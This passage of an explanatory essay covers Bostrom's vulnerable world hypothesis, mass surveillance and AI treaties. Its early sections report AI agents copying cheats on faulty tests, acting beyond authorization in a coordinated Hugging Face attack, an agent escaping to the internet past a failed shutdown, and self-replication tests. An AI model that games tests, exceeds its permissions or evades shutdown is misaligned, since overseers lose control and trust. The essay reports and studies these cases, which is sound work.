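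Several results limit what this cheating implies about catastrophe. It consisted of a few lines of bad code, and when the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rules. In another experiment, agents that had seen an accepted cheat often cheated again later in the same conversation, but a fresh agent given only their notes cheated little more than usual. Behavior also varied by model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat, though Vaid notes that another study found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

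The problem for the at-least-one formula does carry over. An agent tested alone can be less than a tenth as likely to misbehave as it is in a group where another agent has already misbehaved.

### Teams in which nobody checks

Agents can also do harm together without any of them breaking a rule. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine (a manager and eight programmers), all running on the same Claude model. In one task, the agents had to build software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep costs below $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both on the data provided.

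Teams of AI agents sacrificed more safety than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, teams caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than single agents did. The gap was about 35 points with two older models and 5 points or less with two others. More capable models did not always have larger gaps. On a second task, building a news recommender that avoids misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points.

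Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap between single agents and teams to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams kept to their own part of the work, tested the finished program less often, and were less likely to fix a problem they found. These behaviors statistically accounted for 84% of the gap, although they explained the recommender results less well. Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. The best remedy was to put one agent in charge of safety and have the manager write a safety specification.

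This is almost the reverse of the unilateralist's curse, in which a larger group is more likely to contain someone who acts when nobody should. The risk here is that nobody in a larger group might test the whole program, even though somebody should. If each of nine agents independently had a 30% chance of testing it, at least one would do so 96% of the time. But being in a team can lower each member's chance. If a lone agent tests the program 90% of the time, a team of nine is less likely to test it than the lone agent once each member's chance falls below 23%.

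The hospital was simulated, and even in a real hospital such software would cause only a local disaster. The result is more worrying for systems that many people depend on, because a developer could test each agent alone, find that it acts carefully, and then deploy a group of agents that doesn't.

### Can agents copy and sustain themselves?

An agent that exists only on its developer's computers is easy to stop. It would be a more independent actor if it could copy itself elsewhere and keep the copies running. In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University reported that two open-weight models had made working copies of themselves, one in 5 of 10 attempts and the other in 9 of 10. But the models already had access to their own files, and copying files on a computer they can use is easier than getting copies onto other computers and keeping them running.

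In 2025 AISI published RepliBench, which tests the separate skills an agent would need to spread across the internet: obtaining its weights, acquiring money and computers, installing itself and staying in operation. Given ten tries at each task, the best model then available, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, succeeded more than half the time on 15 of 20 groups of tasks, but on only 9 groups in their hardest versions. Models had trouble passing identity checks and setting up copies that would last. RepliBench did not test whether a model could complete the whole sequence. AISI later reported that the best success rate on its self-replication tests rose from 5% in 2023 to about 60% in 2025.

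Models have become much better at hacking since these results, so their failures in 2025 are weak evidence that they can't steal weights or break into computers today. Keeping copies running is a different problem, because a large model needs expensive machines, and whoever pays for them may notice.

Whether an AI agent's copies would multiply depends on how many new copies each one makes, on average, before someone shuts it down. At an average of 1.2, one agent would become about 38 after twenty rounds of copying, while at 0.8 the line would almost certainly have died out. Defenders therefore only need to shut copies down faster than they multiply. Even a growing population would cause a catastrophe only if the copies also had some way to do enormous harm.

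An agent's project can also continue after the agent stops, even if nobody copies its weights. During the Hugging Face attack, the agent that started the July message board passed its work to another agent with the same task and a larger computing budget. A few days earlier, OpenAI had wiped a previous board when it rebuilt the server, and agents soon made a new one.

### The "state of vulnerability"

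Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, written for the research organization Apollo Research, describe a danger that sounds much like Bostrom's. In their account, society is in a "state of vulnerability" when advanced AI systems have enough capability, resources and permissions to cause a loss of control, or could get them on their own. Disaster then requires a trigger, which could be misalignment or a malfunction in a system whose goals are fine.

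| | Bostrom's vulnerability | The Playbook's state of vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| Who or what causes the harm | People and states, or an accident with a new technology | AI systems |
| What the term means | Devastation is extremely likely by default | Loss of control needs only a trigger |
| Size of the harm | At least 15% of people dead, or an equivalent economic collapse | From serious national damage to human extinction |
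| Main response | Policing and global governance | Limits on what AI systems can reach and do |

Stix and colleagues think society will probably enter this state of vulnerability unless it manages the pressures well, because companies and governments have strong reasons to give AI systems more important work and wider access. They think a society in this state is very likely to face a threat of losing control at some point. Solving alignment would not be enough, since malfunctions could still happen. They recommend holding the state of vulnerability "in a condition of perennial suspension", which resembles Bostrom's stabilization.

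They give no probabilities, and the total risk could stay low if the yearly chance of a threat fell fast enough. A threat also may not become a disaster. In their taxonomy, a "deviation" is an event that does some harm but falls short of a national emergency, and the Hugging Face attack would probably count as a deviation.

AI systems differ from easy nukes in one hopeful way, which is that their access comes largely from people, who can refuse or revoke it. Nobody can change the fact of physics that makes easy nukes dangerous. Stix and colleagues advise giving each AI system only the permissions its task requires and checking whether a failure could spread to other systems. That advice would help less against an agent that could obtain access by itself, as the agents in July did.

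### Harder to deter, easier to switch off

Fear of prison restrains many people, but an AI agent can't be imprisoned. During the Hugging Face attack, one agent noted that its actions were "arguably unauthorized" and could be risky, then cited the goal of finding a solution. Warnings can still affect what agents do. In one of Vaid's experiments, copying fell from 96% to 68% when an added line said that an audit had reversed a teammate's accepted cheat and penalized the teammate. It is unclear whether mentioning the reversal, the penalty or both caused the drop. The law can also punish the companies and people who run agents, most of whom have a great deal to lose, unlike Bostrom's apocalyptic residual.

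Agents also recruit more easily than human extremists do. In July, hundreds of agents joined an attack within days of the first message, and recruiting them required no money, friendship or ideology.

On the other hand, agents depend on computers and accounts, which leave records. METR and Redwood Research could read the agents' reasoning as well as their actions, and police almost never have such evidence about a human attacker. OpenAI also locked away the weights of the main model involved. A company can stop every copy that it controls with one such step, which no government can do to a human movement.

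Records help only if someone acts on them. An OpenAI team saw agents using a message board in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem on July 5 did not know how much it mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several other signs. Agents rebuilt the board on July 8, and the alert that led investigators to them came on July 19.

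OpenAI then tightened its controls, but on September 20 an agent working on an information-search task found a way to send queries to a public chatbot. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* that the company stopped running its most capable models while it fixed the gap. The pause lasted until October 1. By then, Kahn adds, OpenAI had acknowledged dozens of other unauthorized actions by agents, some of which affected government websites in the United States and Australia. OpenAI reported no destructive actions by the September agent, but the failure to stop it promptly is more troubling. Monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026).

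OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes several layers of protection, from sandboxes during research to monitoring after release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) reports that training now takes place offline, and that a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. For research jobs, OpenAI can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. That would have made a large difference in September but almost none in July, when the agents worked for eleven days before anyone gave such an order.

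All of these controls depend on one company running every copy, which is impossible with open-weight models. OpenAI expects open models to soon be about as capable as the July agents.

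## Would watching everyone prevent catastrophe?

When anyone can use a dangerous technology, controlling the technology itself may be impossible. Bostrom considers watching the people instead.

Bostrom argues for mass surveillance by ruling out the alternatives. In the easy nukes scenario, secrecy and confiscation both fail, and threats of punishment don't deter the apocalyptic residual. Extra caution by responsible scientists doesn't restrain anyone else. The remaining option is to stop attackers while they are preparing, which requires the state to see what people are doing as they do it.

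Bostrom discusses surveillance as a general defense because the next weapon may lack a weak point, such as dependence on a rare ingredient, that would allow a milder response. He adds that surveillance would work only if preparing an attack took long enough for someone to intervene, was visible, and looked different from things people should be free to do. If someone could assemble a weapon in five minutes with movements that looked like cooking, even complete surveillance might fail.

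Surveillance also does much less against the other types of vulnerability. In "worse global warming", a Type-2b case, governments could punish polluters afterwards and tolerate a few who escaped. Surveillance might even worsen Type-2a dangers, which come mainly from states. Bostrom notes that the bloodiest wars have depended on governments that were very good at taxing, conscripting and persuading their own citizens.

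### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom illustrates intensive surveillance with an imaginary system, the High-tech Panopticon. The original Panopticon was a prison that the philosopher Jeremy Bentham designed in the 18th century, in which an unseen guard could watch any inmate. Bostrom's version works as follows:

1. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with microphones and with cameras facing in several directions. People may remove it only where other sensors cover them, which includes most buildings and vehicles.
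2. The tag continuously sends encrypted video and sound to remote computers. AI software there classifies what the wearer is doing from hand movements, nearby objects and other clues.
3. If the software detects something suspicious, it forwards the recording to a monitoring station, where a "freedom officer" watches and listens.
4. The officer can ask the wearer for an explanation or a better view, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone.
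5. If the wearer keeps refusing to stop after repeated warnings, the police may make an arrest.

The software blurs intimate body parts, and it can hide faces and names until investigators need them. Other people and AI systems watch the officers for abuses. Bostrom chose the Orwellian names to remind readers of the other ways a government could use such a system.

In one variation, the software sends an anonymized recording to 100 randomly chosen citizens, and the authorities see it only if at least ten of the citizens think it deserves investigation. If each citizen had an independent 5% chance of misjudging an innocent recording, only about 3% of innocent recordings would reach the authorities. But if the software flagged 8 million people a day, the citizens would have to watch 800 million recordings a day, one for every ten people on Earth.

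### What would it cost?

Bostrom calculates that if the system cost about $140 per person per year, it could cover everyone for less than 1% of world GDP. The system would be affordable at that price, but he doesn't estimate what it would cost today.

The world now has about 8.3 billion people and produces roughly $120 trillion a year. Watching everyone at $140 each would cost $1.16 trillion, or 0.97% of output, which is less than half of world military spending. In 2019 the share would have been about 1.2% at market exchange rates, so Bostrom was presumably adjusting for price differences between countries. If the $140 had risen with American inflation since then, to about $180, the share today would again be about 1.2%.

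In a country with an average income of $1,000, $140 per person a year is 14% of income, so richer countries would have to pay for much of the system. The budget is also tight, because $140 a year is only 1.6 cents an hour to cover the device, data transmission, storage, AI analysis and officers. Bostrom thinks the system could still save money overall, because it would nearly eliminate many crimes and reduce spending on police, courts and prisons.

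### False alarms and missed attackers

Very few of the people watched by a global surveillance system would be attackers. At Bostrom's rate of one per million, a population of 8 billion would include 8,000 attackers. Suppose the system catches 99% of them, or 7,920. The table shows how many innocent people it would also flag at different false-alarm rates.

| False-alarm rate | Innocent people flagged | Innocent people per attacker caught |
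|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 8 million | About 1,010 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 | About 101 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 80,000 | About 10 |
| 1 in a million | 8,000 | About 1 |

Bostrom expects that if a few great cities were destroyed, the public would strongly support imprisoning 100 innocent people for every real plotter, though he doesn't endorse that ratio. Meeting the ratio would require a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 10,000 and would mean imprisoning about 800,000 innocent people. The world's prisons now hold about 11 million people.

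He also mentions a policy of locking up anyone who seems more than 1% likely to attempt mass murder, which implies nearly the same ratio. If one person in a million is an attacker, reaching 1% requires evidence that is about 10,000 times as common among attackers as among everyone else. Buying fertilizer or searching for information about pathogens is much weaker evidence than that, because so many innocent people do it.

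The rates in the table apply to each person once, but the tags would run all the time. With a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 per day, the software would flag about 3.6% of all people in a year, or nearly 290 million. To flag only 800,000 in a year, it could make no more than one mistake in 3.65 million person-days. London's Metropolitan Police scanned about 3.1 million faces in the year to September 2025 and reported ten false alerts, or one per 310,000. That rate would be almost twelve times too high, and matching a face to a list of wanted people is much easier than recognizing an unfamiliar weapon.

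A false alarm doesn't have to lead to prison. If officers could clear 90% of innocent people after a short conversation, a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 would fall to 1 in 10,000 before any police arrived. But officers would also clear some attackers by mistake. If they cleared 5% of those the software had flagged, the system would miss about 480 attackers instead of 80.

How much harm those 80 could do depends on the weapon. If each destroyed a city and killed a million people, 80 million would die. That would be more deaths than in the Second World War, but well below the threshold of 1.2 billion for civilizational devastation. The system would still have prevented devastation on that scale, unless the loss of so many cities caused an economic collapse. If a single release of a pathogen could devastate civilization, missing even one person could be catastrophic. For a 95% chance of missing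 none of the 8,000, the system would need a 99.9994% chance of catching each one.

Surveillance is more promising if few people are both willing and able to attack. Applying Bostrom's rate to Righetti's estimate of how many people could engineer an epidemic virus with AI coaching gives a 63% chance that at least one of them is willing to attack. A system that caught 99% of willing people would reduce the chance of one getting through to about 1%.

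That result assumes that the system's mistakes are independent. If all the tags used the same software, an attacker who found a blind spot could tell others, and they could all evade detection. The system must also stop the attacks it detects. In September 2026, OpenAI's monitoring caught an agent's breach, but the automatic shutdown failed.

### Turnkey totalitarianism

Bostrom argues against waiting until a dangerous technology appears before building a surveillance system, because a reliable system would take many years to build and the warning might come only days before the first attack. He suggests that governments could build the capability in advance and leave most of it switched off. This would already end one part of the semi-anarchic default condition, because the state would have the power to prevent attacks even if it rarely used it.

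He calls this "turnkey totalitarianism", because a future ruler would only have to turn the key. He quotes the writer Julian Sanchez, who imagines cameras in every home that the police may activate only with a warrant. Officials might obey the law for years, but the cameras would be hard to remove, and sooner or later somebody might use them out of panic or malice.

Bostrom argues that building a surveillance system carefully in calm times might reduce the risk of tyranny, because it could prevent a hasty and more dangerous project after an attack. He adds that even if the system increased that risk, protection against mass destruction might justify the increase.

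The first answer depends on whether governments would otherwise build something worse. They plausibly would after losing a city, but an existing system could also be the starting point for a harsher one. The second answer depends on numbers that nobody has. Suppose that a dormant system had a 1% chance each year of falling into the hands of a tyrant. Over 50 years, the chance would be about 40%. If there was a 20% chance of a Type-1 catastrophe in the same period and the system would prevent half of such catastrophes, it would reduce that risk by only 10 percentage points. The system would then be worth having only if the catastrophe was at least four times as bad as the tyranny. It might well be if people could overthrow the tyrant after a few decades, but the tyrant could use the system to prevent that.

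### Surveillance with limits built in

Bostrom suggests making abuse harder through "structured transparency", in which several independent parties must agree before the system can operate, and each official sees only the information needed for a particular decision. Suppose five parties hold keys, and each has a 10% chance of agreeing to an abuse and a 95% chance of responding in time to a real emergency.

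| Keys needed | Chance that an abuse goes ahead | Chance that a real emergency gets a response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | Over 99.99% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 99.9% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 77% |

Requiring three of five keys looks like an excellent compromise, but only if the parties holding them are independent. A government that could appoint or threaten all five parties would in effect control all the keys.

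Cryptography can enforce some limits without relying on anyone's good character. For example, police looking for phones that were near several crime scenes would normally collect the number of every phone near each scene, including thousands that belong to innocent people. Computer scientists have designed a way to compare the lists while they are encrypted, so the police see only the numbers that appear on all of them. In 2020, a group led by Andrew Trask and Emma Bluemke brought such techniques together and extended the idea to checking that the data and results are genuine, and to controlling who can change the rules.

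These methods work best when investigators can state an exact question in advance, such as which numbers appear on all three lists. A general defense has to answer a much less exact question, whether anyone is preparing an attack of a kind we have never seen. Software could examine the recordings without showing them to anyone, but somebody would still have to decide what it should look for, and a government could quietly add political meetings. Bostrom claims only that a system might be "somewhat resistant" to such abuse. He warns that it could contain design flaws that appear only after a period of normal operation, or inspire other countries to build versions without the safeguards.

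Nielsen asks whether surveillance could increase liberty. He calls this goal "provably beneficial surveillance". It would detect and suppress catastrophic dangers while protecting privacy, freedom of action and most scientific research at least as well as they are protected now. By "provable" he means very strong guarantees, with mathematical proofs where possible and practical safeguards elsewhere, because nobody can prove mathematically how a police force will behave.

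He offers surveillance as an alternative to provably safe AI, which would help only if everyone who built powerful AI chose to build the safe kind. He thinks surveillance tends toward monopoly more than computing does, so a single well-designed system could protect against careless and malicious developers too. But that monopoly would also be dangerous, because citizens would have no alternative if it were used against them.

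Nielsen is surprised, and somewhat encouraged, by how little harm technology companies and the American National Security Agency seem to have done to individuals. Apple, for example, knows far more about him than the Stasi, the East German secret police, knew about the typical citizen. He doesn't recommend these organizations as models, but he wants to know why they have done less harm than the Stasi. Part of the reason is surely that Apple can't arrest anyone. The Panopticon would combine Apple's knowledge with the Stasi's powers, so the companies' record is weak evidence of how it would be used.

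He also points out that most surveillance systems have had little outside oversight or competition, and that their designers put the regime's interests first. That leaves many obvious improvements untried. Nielsen has no design yet, however, and suspects there are better ways out of a vulnerable world.

### Who decides how governments use AI?

A dispute in early 2026 tested one kind of safeguard, a supplier's right to refuse. The US Department of Defense, which had a contract with Anthropic, wanted permission to use the company's AI models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the law had not caught up with AI. The government can buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can combine them into detailed pictures of millions of people's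 lives at once. The department replied that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which it said was already illegal, and that a company should not decide how the military uses its tools.

Neither side gave way. In late February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the department moved to label the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic challenged the measures in court. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours of Trump's order. After public criticism, it added contract language against deliberately using its systems for domestic surveillance of Americans.

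In terms of structured transparency, Anthropic had the power to withhold approval and used it. Its refusal drew attention to the issue and may have influenced OpenAI's contract, but it could not stop a government that had other suppliers. Such a safeguard needs a law or an agreement that covers every supplier, and open-weight models weaken it further because their developers cannot control who uses them.

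Britain is expanding a narrower form of surveillance. In January 2026 the government announced that it would increase the number of police vans with live facial recognition from 10 to 50. The vans' cameras compare passing faces with a list of wanted people. The home secretary, Shabana Mahmood, had said in an interview that her vision for criminal justice was to use AI to achieve what Bentham had attempted with his Panopticon. Civil liberties groups object that the police scan millions of people they don't suspect of anything. Most of the ten false alerts in London involved Black people, so even a very low error rate can burden one group more than others.

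Bostrom thinks societies could drift toward total surveillance in this gradual way, without any great shock, because each step is convenient, profitable or useful against ordinary crime. Facial recognition vans fall far short of the Panopticon because they can't detect someone mixing chemicals at home. A country could therefore accept many of the political dangers of surveillance long before it had any protection against a Type-1 attack.

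### Costs even if it works

Brewer (2022), in *On the vulnerable world hypothesis*, begins with the most favorable case, a worldwide surveillance system that works extremely well, run by good people and approved democratically by citizens. Even then, she expects constant observation to make people think less freely and become more conventional. She draws on the legal scholar Neil Richards, who argues that new ideas often challenge the mainstream and need time to develop in private. Bostrom sees the same danger but also expects surveillance to make people trust one another more. Brewer doubts this, because part of the value of trust comes from choosing to give it.

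Some people would probably adapt, as most Britons have adapted to street cameras. A duller culture also seems a small price if the alternative is the death of a billion people. Brewer's stronger objections come from dropping the favorable assumptions:

- If bad people gain control, they can use the system to stay in power, perhaps permanently. Someone who wanted to cause mass harm would also have a reason to seek a job inside it.
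- If the system works less well than people believe, governments may neglect other protection, and the next attack will do more damage.
- If citizens haven't agreed to it, they will have less reason to comply, and they may lack the power to correct abuses.
- If some countries refuse to take part, attackers can work there.

She prefers several overlapping defenses, none of which has to be perfect. Three independent measures that each stop 90% of attacks would together stop 99.9%, and a tyrant who captured one would not control the other two. But it would be hard to find three measures that all work against the same unforeseen weapon.

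Another danger is that governments could expand surveillance to other purposes. Bostrom's argument supports only the power to suppress acts that nearly everyone strongly opposes, such as destroying a city. But once a government has paid for cameras that can detect bombs, it could also use them to detect protest leaflets at little extra cost. Ćirković adds that repression could turn more people into would-be attackers.

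In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) criticize research on human extinction more broadly. They worry that governments could use the field's assumptions to justify emergency powers, and they want its policy recommendations to go through a more democratic process. In a later version of the work, they use the term "response risk" for the danger that a remedy does more harm than good. Bostrom accepts that this can happen in his own comparison of surveillance with tyranny. Cremer and Kemp also ask who should make that comparison, since a small group of experts who are frightened of extinction may give too little weight to everything else.

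Ćirković also lists Liedo and Rueda's *In Defense of Posthuman Vulnerability* (2021) among the critical replies to Bostrom, but it has little to do with surveillance. The paper is about whether people should use technology to overcome the limits of human biology, and it mentions Bostrom's hypothesis only in a footnote. Liedo and Rueda argue that nobody can become completely invulnerable, and that depending on one another gives rise to some of our most valuable relationships. One could extend this into a warning against trying to remove every risk. That would be a weak objection to Bostrom, because he is concerned with the deaths of more than a billion people, and Liedo and Rueda themselves favor reducing serious harms.

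### Does Bostrom recommend the Panopticon?

Cremer and Kemp present Bostrom as arguing that the world needs extreme surveillance. His defenders call this unfair, because his argument is conditional and he gives no overall verdict on surveillance.

The defenders read his paper correctly, but the critics reply that how he presented the idea also matters. He published it in a policy journal, beneath a list of policy implications, and he discussed turnkey totalitarianism in a TED talk and in interviews. In 2019 the Oxford student newspaper reported the talk under the headline *Mass surveillance could save us from extinction, claims Professor*. The story said he had argued for mass surveillance, though it also reported his claim that surveillance "may be" necessary. An official who reads only the summary could easily conclude that a philosopher had argued for watching everyone.

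A conditional argument can also change what people consider reasonable, even if its author never asserts the condition. That is a good reason to describe the dangers of surveillance in as much detail as the dangers of technology, which Bostrom deliberately doesn't do, but it isn't a reason to think his conditional claim is false. To refute the claim, a critic would have to show that something less intrusive could stop an attack with a cheap and unforeseen weapon, or that civilization could survive such an attack.

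### Watching AI instead of people

If attackers depend on AI, governments might be able to monitor AI systems and leave most of private life alone. Companies that host models already receive every request, so they need no new surveillance equipment. They can also study how people use the models without reading individual conversations. Clio, a tool Anthropic described in 2024, uses AI to summarize conversations, groups similar ones, and hides groups with too few users. This is a working example of structured transparency, but a company looking for one attacker must eventually examine individual accounts.

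Deciding what to do about those accounts is difficult. In June 2025 OpenAI banned a Canadian user whose conversations described gun violence. Staff discussed telling the police, but the company decided there was no credible or imminent plan. The user opened a second account after the ban, and in February 2026 she killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI has since said it will refer more cases to the police, which will also mean reporting more people who would never have hurt anyone. If it reported one in 100,000 of a billion users, the police would have 10,000 cases to investigate.

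Governments could also monitor computing power. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of specialized chips, which come from a handful of manufacturers, fill large buildings and use as much electricity as a town. That makes training far easier to find than a person with a test tube. Running a finished model takes much less computing power. AISI estimates that a long hacking attempt with an open-weight model costs $46, which is far too little to stand out from what other customers ordinarily spend on rented computers.

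| What governments or companies watch | What they could catch | What they would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Requests to hosted models | Suspicious questions, and patterns across many requests | Privately run models, and plans split among several services |
| Large computing centers | The training of powerful new models | Existing models, and small changes such as removing safeguards |
| Customers who rent computers | Known criminals and unusually large orders | Small orders, false identities and privately owned machines |
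| Everyone, all the time | Physical preparation, with or without AI | Attackers who exploit blind spots or act too quickly |

Even perfect monitoring of hosted models would miss attackers who run models privately. Suppose companies caught 99% of the attackers who used their hosted models, but half of Bostrom's 8,000 attackers ran models privately. The companies would miss about 4,040 people. If only a tenth ran models privately, the companies would still miss about 870. Bringing more use under monitoring would help much more than raising the detection rate from 99% to 100%, but the most determined attackers are the most likely to avoid monitoring.

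Monitoring AI use would work better against attacks that need the newest models, since those models usually start out on a company's own computers. It would also give investigators more evidence when an attacker used AI for months than when a single answer was enough. But once a sufficiently dangerous model can run on an ordinary computer, finding every copy would mean inspecting what people do on their own machines, which is much of the surveillance that monitoring AI was supposed to replace.

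## Would stronger global governance solve the problem?

A country that could stop every attacker within its own borders would still be exposed to attackers in other countries. If a single release of a pathogen could kill billions, Bostrom thinks it would be "unacceptable" for even one state to lack the means to stop its citizens from misusing it. A state might refuse to adopt such means for good reasons, such as a constitutional right to privacy, but Bostrom compares such a state to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists.

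The UN has 193 member states. If each independently had a 99% chance of keeping effective safeguards, the chance that all of them did would be about 14%. Raising that chance to 95% would require each state to be about 99.97% reliable.

A gap in global governance in one state matters less if it takes many attacks to devastate civilization. A state with 1% of the world's population would contain about 80 of the 8,000 people in Bostrom's estimate of the apocalyptic residual. Even if each of them destroyed a city, they would kill far too few people to devastate civilization. But would-be attackers could move there from other states.

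In a Type-2a vulnerability, the danger comes from states, and domestic policing doesn't restrain the government that runs it. Bostrom writes that with effective global governance the solution "becomes trivial", because a world authority could forbid all states to use the technology destructively. It could order nuclear disarmament and send inspectors to verify it, or keep its own arsenal to deter cheating. But it is very hard to create an authority that could enforce this ban on the United States or China.

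The hypothesis supports stronger global governance only as a power to settle disputes that would otherwise end in civilizational devastation. According to Bostrom, this power need not come from a world government, or even be fully legitimate. In theory, one superpower could supply it if it became dominant enough to impose safeguards on everyone else in an emergency, though he doesn't recommend this. The United States came closest to such dominance between 1945 and 1949, when it alone had atomic bombs. Bertrand Russell argued then for threatening the Soviet Union with war if it refused international control, but the American government never tried to force it to accept. A state that seeks such dominance also gives its rivals a reason to strike before it succeeds, which is itself a Type-2a danger.

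### The record since 1945

On June 14, 1946, the American financier Bernard Baruch told a new UN commission on atomic energy, "We are here to make a choice between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Lewis-Jones, 2025, *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security*). The Baruch Plan would have had an international authority own or manage uranium mines and the plants that make bomb material. The idea came from an earlier American report, which noted that inspectors would struggle to tell a peaceful plant from a military one. If the authority alone could run such plants, any national plant would be a violation, whatever its purpose.

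The plan failed because the two sides disagreed about the order of events. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working, and it wanted to bar any country from vetoing punishments. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and insisted on keeping its veto. The Soviets would have had to admit inspectors while their rival still had the only bombs under the American order, while the Soviet order would have had the Americans disarm before anyone could check what the Soviets were doing.

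The leaders may also have disagreed about the danger itself. The forum post *my new article on how x risky technology gets locked in*, which introduces the journal article *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), says that leading scientists and many politicians called for international control, but that President Truman was only half persuaded and Stalin apparently not at all. In *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, Uchaev and Kvartalnov study the same talks and the climate talks of 1987 to 1992, and conclude that policymakers in a world of sovereign states tend to "eternalize" such threats, roughly, to accept them as a lasting condition.

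Later agreements achieved more. The world's stock of nuclear warheads has fallen from 70,000 in 1986 to about 12,000, but most of the cuts came after the rivalry had eased, as the Cold War was ending. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons, expired in February 2026. The remaining warheads could still kill an enormous number of people. Lewis-Jones cites a set of war games about a conflict over Taiwan in which 3 of 15 games ended in a large nuclear exchange, with hundreds of millions of casualties. War games are designed to explore how a crisis might develop, so 3 in 15 is not an estimate of the chance that such a war would go nuclear.

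The Montreal Protocol of 1987 succeeded under much easier conditions. Few companies made ozone-destroying chemicals, and DuPont alone made about a quarter of the world's supply. Substitutes were affordable, and the same companies could profit from selling them. The treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and a fund later helped poorer countries pay for the change. Every UN member joined, and together they have phased out about 99% of the chemicals. Scientists could also detect cheating. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned chemical had been rising for several years, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions soon fell again.

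The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which has no inspectors, shows what can happen when violations are hard to detect. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built a biological weapons program with tens of thousands of staff. Western governments learned the program's true scale only after a senior scientist defected in 1989.

| | Few producers? | Visible violations? | Cheap substitutes? |
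|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone-destroying chemicals | Yes | Yes, after a delay | Yes |
| Nuclear weapons | Yes | Usually | No |
| Biological weapons | No | Rarely | For states, yes: other weapons |
| Training leading AI models | Yes | Mostly, while it needs huge sites | Only in part: existing models |
| Running downloaded AI models | No | No | No |

The training of leading AI models has two of the three features that helped the Montreal Protocol succeed. It lacks the third because a government that stopped training would fear that a rival was gaining a military advantage. In that respect it is closer to nuclear weapons. A treaty would be least likely to control models that people have already downloaded, which are the ones a lone attacker can most easily misuse.

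### How an AI treaty might work

Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence. They propose that governments first build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI development everywhere. Governments could later use it to impose a "Halt", a worldwide moratorium until researchers had good reason to think that progress could safely resume, which might take decades. Governments could agree to build the switch without agreeing that they would ever need it. Bostrom's idea of a surveillance system that stays mostly off has the same appeal, but both proposals raise the worry of who might one day activate the system.

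Barnett and Scher compare this plan with three alternatives. In a "US National Project", the American government races to build advanced AI and gain control over its development worldwide. "Light-Touch" resembles the present, with private companies and little regulation. Under "Threat of Sabotage", countries slow one another down by threatening to disrupt rival projects. They rate the risks as follows:

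| | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These ratings are the judgments of two people who favor the first option. Even so, they rate the risk of misuse as low for three of the four options, so their case for a treaty over an American project depends on the other risks. The American project is the closest of the four to Bostrom's dominant superpower. By their ratings, it would keep dangerous AI away from terrorists but carry a high risk of war and of a lasting bad regime.

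*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), also from MIRI, turns the idea into a draft agreement. It measures training runs in FLOP, the number of basic arithmetic operations they use.

- Members would ban new training runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 20 times the upper limit.
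- Nobody could keep computing power equal to more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the monitored chips.
- A technical body would coordinate the restrictions. It would also rely on interviews and whistleblowers, and members would restrict research that makes cheating harder to detect.
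- Members would control exports of AI chips and of what is needed to make them, and could use sanctions and visa bans against countries that refused to cooperate.

The limit of 16 chips makes large secret projects slow. Running at 40% of their peak speed, the chips would take about 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and about five years to reach 10^24. If inspectors had a 20% chance each year of finding the site, it would have a one-in-three chance of staying hidden that long.

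Better training methods would weaken this protection. If the computing needed to train a given model kept halving every eight months, a model that now takes 10^24 FLOP would take only 10^22 after about four and a half years. A secret group could then train it in 18 days. The technical body would have to keep lowering the limits, or governments would have to restrict research into more efficient training as well.

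Whistleblowers could help a great deal, because one informant is enough to expose a secret project. If a project had 200 staff, and each independently had a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, there would be an 87% chance of at least one report that year. The Soviet biological weapons program shows why this figure can't be relied on. It employed far more people, but they lived in a closed state that punished disclosure, and the program's true scale stayed hidden for well over a decade.

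The draft would do little about models that already exist. Sixteen H100s together have about 1.3 terabytes of memory, enough to run many open-weight models, so an attacker could use one without exceeding the limit on chips. A halt would therefore be most valuable if it began before any downloadable model could guide a beginner through making a pathogen.

### Where governments stand in late 2026

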